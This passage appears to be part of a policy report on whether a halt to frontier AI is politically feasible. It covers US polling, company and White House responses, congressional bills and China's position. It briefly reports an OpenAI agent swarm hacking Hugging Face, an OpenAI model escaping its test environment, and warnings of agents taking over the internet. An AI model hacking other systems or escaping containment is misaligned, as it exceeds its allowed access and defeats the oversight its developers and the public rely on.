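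People who want AI to slow down, but are asked only about the Sanders–Casar bill, can express that wish only by supporting it. Quinnipiac's poll also offered the milder option of slowing down. Its answers for stopping and slowing down total 77%, which is consistent with the 68% support for the bill. If both polls had questioned the same people, and everyone who chose stopping also supported the bill, then about four-fifths of those who chose slowing down must have supported it too. On that rough calculation, 30% of Americans prefer a pause to the other options, and nearly 40% would prefer a slowdown but accept a pause as better than nothing.

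Support also depends on whether the pause has a promised end. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds like a temporary delay for a specific purpose. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop development, likely in part because that option had no such condition. A poll that implies an early end will exaggerate support for an open-ended halt like the one in the MIRI draft. The bill has the same problem, because its pause would last only until a regulator had made rules. It also combines the pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a yes doesn't show which part the voter supported.

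Undecided people account for some of the difference. In Public First's poll, 22% did not know, while about 7% took no side on the bill in the other poll. Among people with an opinion, 61% preferred a pause and 73% supported the bill. Public First also gave respondents an argument for a pause, that AI is already good enough, and one against, that more development would bring significant benefits.

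People also tend to agree with any sensible-sounding proposal a pollster reads out. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. At least 37% therefore supported both. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterwards, which is consistent, but others were probably approving of caution in general.

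Small changes in a question's wording affect poll results less than the list of answer options does. In 2023, YouGov tried different versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, and support stayed between 58% and 61%.

The majority for slower AI predates the September news. In August 2023, a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution, found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). In May 2026, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The figure was 64% in AP-NORC's September poll and half of voters in another September poll, described in Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*. These numbers do not establish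 a decline, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* criticizes this lack of standard, long-running surveys.

### What people are worried about

Many voters share the advocates' fear of losing control of AI. In polling by Quinnipiac University, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Roughly eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

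A government could respond to misuse and job losses without a halt. Safety standards, limits on what companies may sell and help for displaced workers would all be easier to enact, and none would require China's consent. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, well above any figure for a pause. In an eleven-country survey reported in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026), demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply if new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Some support for stopping AI might therefore disappear if governments dealt with misuse and job losses, even if the risk of losing control of AI stayed the same.

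### Competition with China

Most Americans also want their country to compete on AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China on AI, and most respondents in the CBS survey wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Gallup found that 79% think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Fewer Americans feel strongly about leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Another 34% called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's figure. The share answering extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it rose from 26% of people under 30 to 56% of those aged 65 and over.

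When polls ask people to choose between AI safety and keeping the lead in AI, majorities usually choose safety. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of keeping the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In the firm's poll a year earlier, a majority wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Most voters seem to want both safety and the lead, but to care more about safety. Trump's supporters are the main exception. Nearly half of them told Public First that the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

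A poll question can also skew answers by leaving out the downside of one option. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but the question did not say that this would mean losing the country's lead. TechNet (2025), an industry group, asked whether people worried that a "fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China". Two-thirds were concerned, but the question did not ask them to accept less safety in exchange for avoiding that problem.

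Almost all these questions are about American restraint while China remains free to continue. An enforced halt would bind China too, which would remove the most common objection to slowing down if voters believed China would comply. Their support would also be affected by which country they think is ahead. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the United States is, although the researchers cited earlier estimate that the best Chinese companies are six to 12 months behind. A voter who thinks China leads might support a halt because it would stop China's progress, or oppose it because it would keep the United States in second place.

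### Treaties, inspectors and costs

Few pollsters have asked about an international agreement, and none of the five September polls appears to have done so. The closest question is from June 2024, when the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent, through safety restrictions and testing, any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted the United States to build such a system as fast as possible and outpace China.

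That result is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but it concerns limits that the United States would impose on others from a position of strength. Under a treaty, Americans would have to accept the same limits and inspections themselves. Daniel Colson, director of the institute behind the poll, told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people overwhelmingly wanted development with guardrails.

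Other evidence is only suggestive. International bodies were the most common answer when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide whether companies develop expert-level and superhuman AI. The campaign group PauseAI claims in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that more than 60% of people support a treaty to ban artificial general intelligence. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. But someone who distrusts both the United States and China could still want them to inspect each other, perhaps because of that distrust.

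No major pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, or whether they would support sanctions or military strikes against a country that kept training frontier models. Opponents of a treaty would attack these terms first. Support for a treaty in the abstract could fall a long way once voters heard about them, and there is no good basis for guessing how far.

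The evidence on how people weigh the drawbacks is almost as thin. Pollsters usually describe the downside of caution as slower AI or a smaller lead. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% accepted safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they would hardly see that as a drawback. A harder test would mention lower share prices, smaller pensions or later medical treatments. Without such a test, polls can't show how voters would react to the economic losses that the MIRI drafters expect.

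### Opinion outside the United States

Public First asked adults in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain the same question it asked Americans. About half also wanted a pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country preferred to continue. In Canada and Britain, 53% would let their country fall behind for the sake of safety.

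European Union countries have less to give up in a halt than the United States or China. As Digi24 notes, the EU has almost no developers of frontier models, and its best contender is the French company Mistral. Public support there could make it easier to bring allies into a halt that Washington and Beijing had already agreed to, but it would put little direct pressure on those two governments, which have to agree first.

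European opinion may also be less settled than the Public First poll suggests. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, against 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Dessewffy concludes that people want rules, not bans. The spring 2024 survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli discuss also found support for regulation. Majorities in all eleven countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain, but such an authority is closer to national licensing than to a halt.

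The 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. People can be excited about AI products and still oppose superintelligence, and the survey's broad questions about mood don't distinguish between these attitudes. Still, a government would probably find a halt harder to justify at home if its public expects AI to make the country richer.

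China matters most after the United States, and its public opinion is the least well known. Neither Pew's 25-country survey nor a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries covered China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, as online samples there usually are. Foreign organisations also need official approval for surveys in China, and some people may be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

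Even an excellent Chinese poll would be harder to use as a guide to policy than an American one. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so a majority for or against a pause would not threaten them as it could American leaders. They do worry about unrest, which mass unemployment caused by AI could provoke, but a survey of attitudes to AI would not measure that risk well.

### From support to policy

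PauseAI argues that a pause is politically feasible partly because almost 70% of people support one, so politicians should not regard it as radical. The polls support some of this. A president who proposed a temporary pause would be unlikely to face majority opposition at first, and many Republicans would be open to it. But this level of support is evidently not enough by itself, since a large majority of Americans already wanted slower AI in 2023 and the companies are still racing three years later.

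One reason is that few people vote on AI. In an Emerson College poll of 1,100 likely voters on 19–20 July 2026, the leading issues were threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%), which left 16% for everything else, including AI (Emerson College Polling, *Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). The events of September may have raised AI's share, though probably not to the level of the economy. AI appears more important in Public First's 15-country survey, where just over a third of people ranked it among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, *AI becomes a top global concern*). The two findings are compatible because the Public First question let people choose several concerns and asked about the future.

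In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This probably overstates the effect on votes, because real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and much else, and a Republican who likes guardrails will seldom vote for a Democrat to get them. "Guardrails" is also a vague term, and a candidate can favour them without supporting anything close to a halt.

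Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of whether to pause AI, which Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called "a big strategic error". Candidates in the November 2026 midterms were quicker to support pauses on data centres, and Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. Voters have a more immediate reason to care about data centres. Quinnipiac found that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans would oppose one in their community, for reasons including noise, energy use and the environment.

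Opposition to data centres could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but it is a poor substitute for support for a treaty. If a town rejects a data centre, the developer may build it in another state or abroad. A company could also satisfy many local opponents with quieter cooling or its own power supply and then train the same model.

Voters also doubt that politicians would handle AI well. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) had found that two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would keep AI use appropriate. Because neither party is clearly more trusted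 on AI, either could still gain from taking up the issue. But a halt would require voters to trust officials with secret intelligence, years of negotiation and judgements about when AI had become safe. AI companies are in no position to exploit this distrust, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

It is uncertain how well the majority would survive a campaign against a halt. *Radar Pulse*, by the communications consultancy FGS Global, found that 37% of people, and 46% in the United States, became more positive about AI after hearing about its practical benefits. The firm has an interest in showing that persuasion works, and opinions that improve straight after hearing about the benefits may not stay that way. In the same research, 63% put safety ahead of the global race, so people may come to like AI more without wanting faster development.

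Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank sceptical of AI regulation, dismisses the fear in the Public First poll as a typical technology panic. He told Politico that people had heard frightening stories about AI but had not yet felt its benefits, and pointed out that in every country polled except Spain, at least a third had used it rarely or never. He expects the fear to ease as people gain experience with AI. So far, American polls show worry rising along with use instead. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, six points more than in June, while the share who were extremely or very worried had risen seven points in two years to 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that more Americans were using AI and that opinions of it were getting worse.

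## How Washington and the AI companies have responded

American voters would probably tolerate a pause at first, but only companies and politicians can start one. By early December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump had refused, and Congress had passed none of the AI bills before it. Two of the companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No one with the power to commit the United States had publicly offered to stop development or to admit foreign inspectors.

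### What the companies would do

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its conditions for a pause. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They warn that AI may eventually design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and they expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

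Those conditions are close to the terms of an enforced halt. Several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms and be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark think verifying a pause is harder than counting missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo. One company could stop immediately, but they think that would do little except change which company leads. Anthropic therefore gave up nothing in June. It promised to work on verification and predicted how it would behave under conditions that do not yet exist.

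Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies then made a similar request, signing a statement by mid-September in favor of tools to "pace" automated AI development, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The statement contained no request for any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to wanted only the ability to pause later. A few wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an explosion in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

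On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown now. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, he wrote, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
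2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and the third is entirely up to governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even if all three steps succeeded, the result would be a verified slowdown rather than a halt.

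Amodei also sets a limit on the slowdown. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That limit may not allow the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. If the nearest Chinese company would need six to 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, the democracies would use up their whole lead to gain a year at most. Amodei's plan therefore depends on either an agreement with China or a much longer lead.

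Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a Chinese lead would consist of, since a country can be ahead in models and behind in drones or factories. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This second objection is weaker, because Amodei considers both dangers. He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI, and to threaten democracies militarily if they keep control.

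Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei on the day he published. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* By agreeing, the three men committed themselves to different things.

| Who | Promised or did alone | Left to others or made conditional on them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; research on verification | Slowing or pausing, if other frontier developers verifiably do so |
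| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; short pauses in its own training | Consistent federal safety requirements, which it would welcome but will not wait for |
| Musk | Nothing in his reply, which was "Dario is right" | The coordinated slowdown that he endorsed |

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will delay its work without being forced to. It stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Later that month it again halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped from its test environment, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety requirements (Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*). However, OpenAI chose when each pause began and what would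 end it, and it was responding to failures it had already seen. Under an enforced halt, it would have to stop even when its latest model seemed to be working well, and it could not restart just because its own engineers were satisfied.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic published its June essay a week after confidentially filing to go public, and in the same month that its valuation reached $965 billion, the highest of any AI company (Fortune (2026)). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

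Karpf (2026), a more sympathetic critic, believes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, all three steps would benefit the company, and he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law places them inside banks and regulators can impose heavy fines. Evaluators would work beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay, and Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed.

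His point about evaluators seems right, and it is an argument for legal backing. Amodei also wants legal backing, and asks governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's first step. The charge about motives is harder to assess. Trump has said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that they want it to entrench themselves. Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. That could cost the company money, though a delay may also have had commercial advantages.

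A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A coordinated slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead, but an enforced halt would suit it much less. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, much of which presumably depends on models that don't exist yet. Self-interest would therefore lead companies to support pacing and resist a halt, which is roughly what they have done so far. Their statements are good evidence that they would accept evaluators and shared limits, but weak evidence that they would support the MIRI draft.

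Sacks is right that any company could slow down alone, but his advice doesn't address rivals that keep going. The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, has dismissed the risks as overblown. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out that if even one major developer stays outside an agreement, the risk is almost as high as it would be with no agreement.

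### The White House

Trump answered Amodei the next day, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and blaming the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and told Huang by telephone, in front of a conference audience, that the whole thing was a hoax (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*) and said that the United States would encourage the technology and "not rein it in" (Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*).

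A week later he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies that train frontier models are to monitor them for dangerous capabilities and for signs that they are not following their developers' intentions, and to have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is then to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

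Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It does not limit training or the pace of progress, so it belongs with the company pledges in the table of weaker measures. But the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law, and an auditor with legal powers would be useful under almost any stricter arrangement. At the signing, Trump repeated that the United States could not slow down, because it might fall behind China and other developed countries.

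In November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He had already said in September that "we can put guardrails" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). His readiness to work with Democrats on them, reported in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, was new.

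Trump's most consistent objection is to losing ground to China. An effective agreement that halted frontier AI in both countries would not cause that, so in principle he could support one without contradicting himself. But he also rejects international control and thinks the danger is exaggerated, so he has little reason to make concessions for a halt. To support one, he would need to change his mind about the danger as well as about China.

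His opposition also makes smaller steps harder. Leicht says that for pacing to work, the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, turn any industry consensus into law so that no company could defect, and then extend the arrangement to other countries. Without the president's support, the companies could not get past the first step. Some argue he could even use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating.

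### The bills in Congress

Besides the Sanders–Casar bill to pause AI, members of Congress have put forward three proposals to regulate it. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main provisions | How close it comes to a halt |
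|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules | A halt within the United States, though the pause is temporary |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the regulator block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Could stop particular models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Could stop releases |
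| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Could impose a national slowdown |

Of the four, only the Sanders–Casar bill would require a halt. None appears to provide for foreign inspectors, and none would bind China. The MONITOR Act's central requirement also applies late, when a company seeks approval to release a model. While waiting, the company might still use the model internally to develop the next one, which is the activity that worries Amodei most.

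The SAFE AI Act would do more to prepare for an international agreement, because it would give the United States the legal power to limit AI progress and officials who knew what was happening inside the companies. A treaty's inspectors would need such officials to work with. The draft has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, which would be before those measures began.

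Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. They will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes, which matters because Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had warned against an emergency session to regulate AI. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any AI law in 2027 will probably need Trump's signature and some Republican votes. Republicans do not always side with the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of its Commerce Committee, had championed. But that vote protected states' right to regulate, and many senators who voted to remove the moratorium would oppose a national pause.

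### What a treaty needs from the Senate

A formal treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. A party with 51 seats would need 16 votes from the other side. The Senate has approved arms control treaties before, including the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 and New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. But a treaty banning nuclear tests won only 48 votes in 1999. Republican senators would probably find it easier to support an AI treaty negotiated by Trump than the same treaty negotiated by a Democrat, so his opposition to a halt also makes Senate approval less likely.

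Inspections would need legislation as well. In 1998 Congress passed a separate law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants but allowed the president to refuse any inspection he judged a threat to national security. Senators would very likely want the same exception for data centres that do military work. China would then want one too, and each country could legally keep inspectors out of the buildings the other worried about most.

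A president can avoid the two-thirds rule for treaties. Richard Nixon asked both chambers to approve the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles by simple majority, and presidents make many lesser agreements on their own authority. Such agreements are quicker to make but easier to abandon. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it three years later. That may not matter much for a hotline or a short pause. But a halt meant to last decades would have to survive several changes of president, and China would have less reason to dismantle its programme if the next president could cancel the deal.

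### The American case against a treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, welcome dialogue between countries on AI safety but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits. They argue that the country has the most to lose because it leads in AI, and that many of the feared dangers are overblown. Countries do not agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and limits on AI might restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which governments and companies are unlikely to grant. In their view, authoritarian states would cheat and use the time to catch up or move ahead.

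The disagreement about values is a serious problem for a treaty on AI ethics but less so for a halt, because two governments can count arithmetic operations without agreeing on what a chatbot should be allowed to say. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training compute could also check chips more than code. The objection about access applies to other parts of the MIRI draft, such as the ban on some kinds of research and the rule that developers must submit their training code for medium-sized runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators employee-like access, so companies are evidently willing to admit some outsiders, though admitting Chinese officials would be a much larger step.

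McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint for the responsible military use of AI as evidence of its attitude. By February 2026, however, both the United States and China were staying out of a similar pledge, Asia Financial reported. McBride and Thierer also make the broader claim that countries break their commitments when their security is at stake. That is a good reason not to sign an agreement without inspections, but it does not rule out one in which the other side would probably discover cheating in time to respond.

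American sceptics fear that a treaty would cost their country its lead. Johnson, for example, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". A joint halt that both countries kept to would preserve that lead, but it would be hard to sell in Beijing if Salib (2026) is right in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He thinks China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he wants Washington to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to push China towards a mutual deal.

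Some American analysts want to prepare for an agreement without yet deciding whether to have one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the government to speed up work on verification technology and keep international cooperation possible. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The verification work would be useful to almost everyone, including supporters of a halt. The longer lead could backfire. Bauschard warns that Beijing might fear it was running out of time and act against Taiwan or American AI projects.

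### What a halt would cost the American economy

On 5 November, as the election results raised fears of tighter regulation and slower construction of data centres, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, according to Vesti.bg. The companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Other news may have contributed, and prices can recover, but a credible plan to stop frontier development altogether would presumably frighten investors more.

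Much of the value of existing AI would survive a halt. Anthropic expects that even if capabilities froze at mid-2026 levels, the economy would change a great deal as more companies adopted the models, and that a firm of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. The MIRI draft would let people keep using those models. The losses would fall mainly on developers, chip designers, data-centre builders and shareholders who have paid for future progress. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, more savers and pension funds will stand to lose from a halt, which will probably make one harder to propose.

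The people who would lose most from a halt are well organised. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that began with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides of the argument about regulation, but nobody is spending comparable sums to support a halt.

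Trump treats the AI industry's growth as a reason not to slow down, and vowed in September to prevent its "destruction". In the worked example from game theory, a president who put the risk of catastrophe at 30% could accept a halt even if the country gave up benefits worth half the value of winning. Trump has called the danger a hoax, so even a halt that gave up very little would seem to him not worth making.

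## China's position and its talks with the United States

China's leaders say that AI must stay under human control and that they want to work with the United States on its risks. They have not offered to stop developing AI, and they are suspicious of American calls to slow down. Since 2023 the two governments have agreed to hold talks, to open a channel for AI incidents and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. None of these agreements requires either country to give up any AI development or admit inspectors.

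### What Beijing has said

Xi Jinping spoke several times in 2026 about keeping AI under control. In Shanghai on 17 July, he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That summer he also called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a similar system. Loss of control is therefore a respectable subject in Chinese politics. But Xi's 2026 remarks don't signal sudden alarm, since he had called for similar monitoring and early warning at a Politburo session in April 2025.

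Xi usually says that AI should always remain under human control. The MIRI researchers believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, anyone who takes Xi's phrase literally should refuse to build one. Xi has not publicly drawn this conclusion. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in October that the two countries should guard against risks and also discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", so that AI promotes prosperity and security (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Wang treated development and safety as a single task and did not suggest that development might have to wait.

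China's main institutional proposal has the same emphasis. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, together with a global action plan that covers international cooperation, technology sharing and governance. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes the organization as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, in which Beijing would write the rules. The organization would be an odd basis for a halt, because sharing technology helps more countries build capable AI. It could still be useful if China ever wanted a halt, since developing countries might more readily follow a body in which they had a voice than a council of only the United States and China.

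Beijing's best-known comment on a slowdown came on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). He was probably objecting to the portrayal of China at least as much as to warnings about AI, although in English he sounds as if he is denying that AI is dangerous. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the same briefing, the phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and the reporter had mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security.

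In an editorial, the state-run newspaper Global Times accused the United States of using a slowdown to preserve its dominance, and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Guo did not make that accusation. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly, but it was answering a separate complaint that Chinese companies copy American models (Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The research firm Omdia believes Beijing sees the calls to slow down as a bid for American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*.

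Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion by asking Washington, in the same essay, to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Beijing was responding to a slowdown designed to keep the United States ahead. No American government has offered it a halt on equal terms, so nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it would answer such an offer.

Other Chinese commentary leaves more room for agreement. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes experts who criticise the idea that the winner of the AI race takes all, and argues that shared risks would remain even after one side won. Western supporters of a halt make the same argument. In June, Tian reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper,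 had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States.

### How Fudan's researchers read Anthropic's proposal

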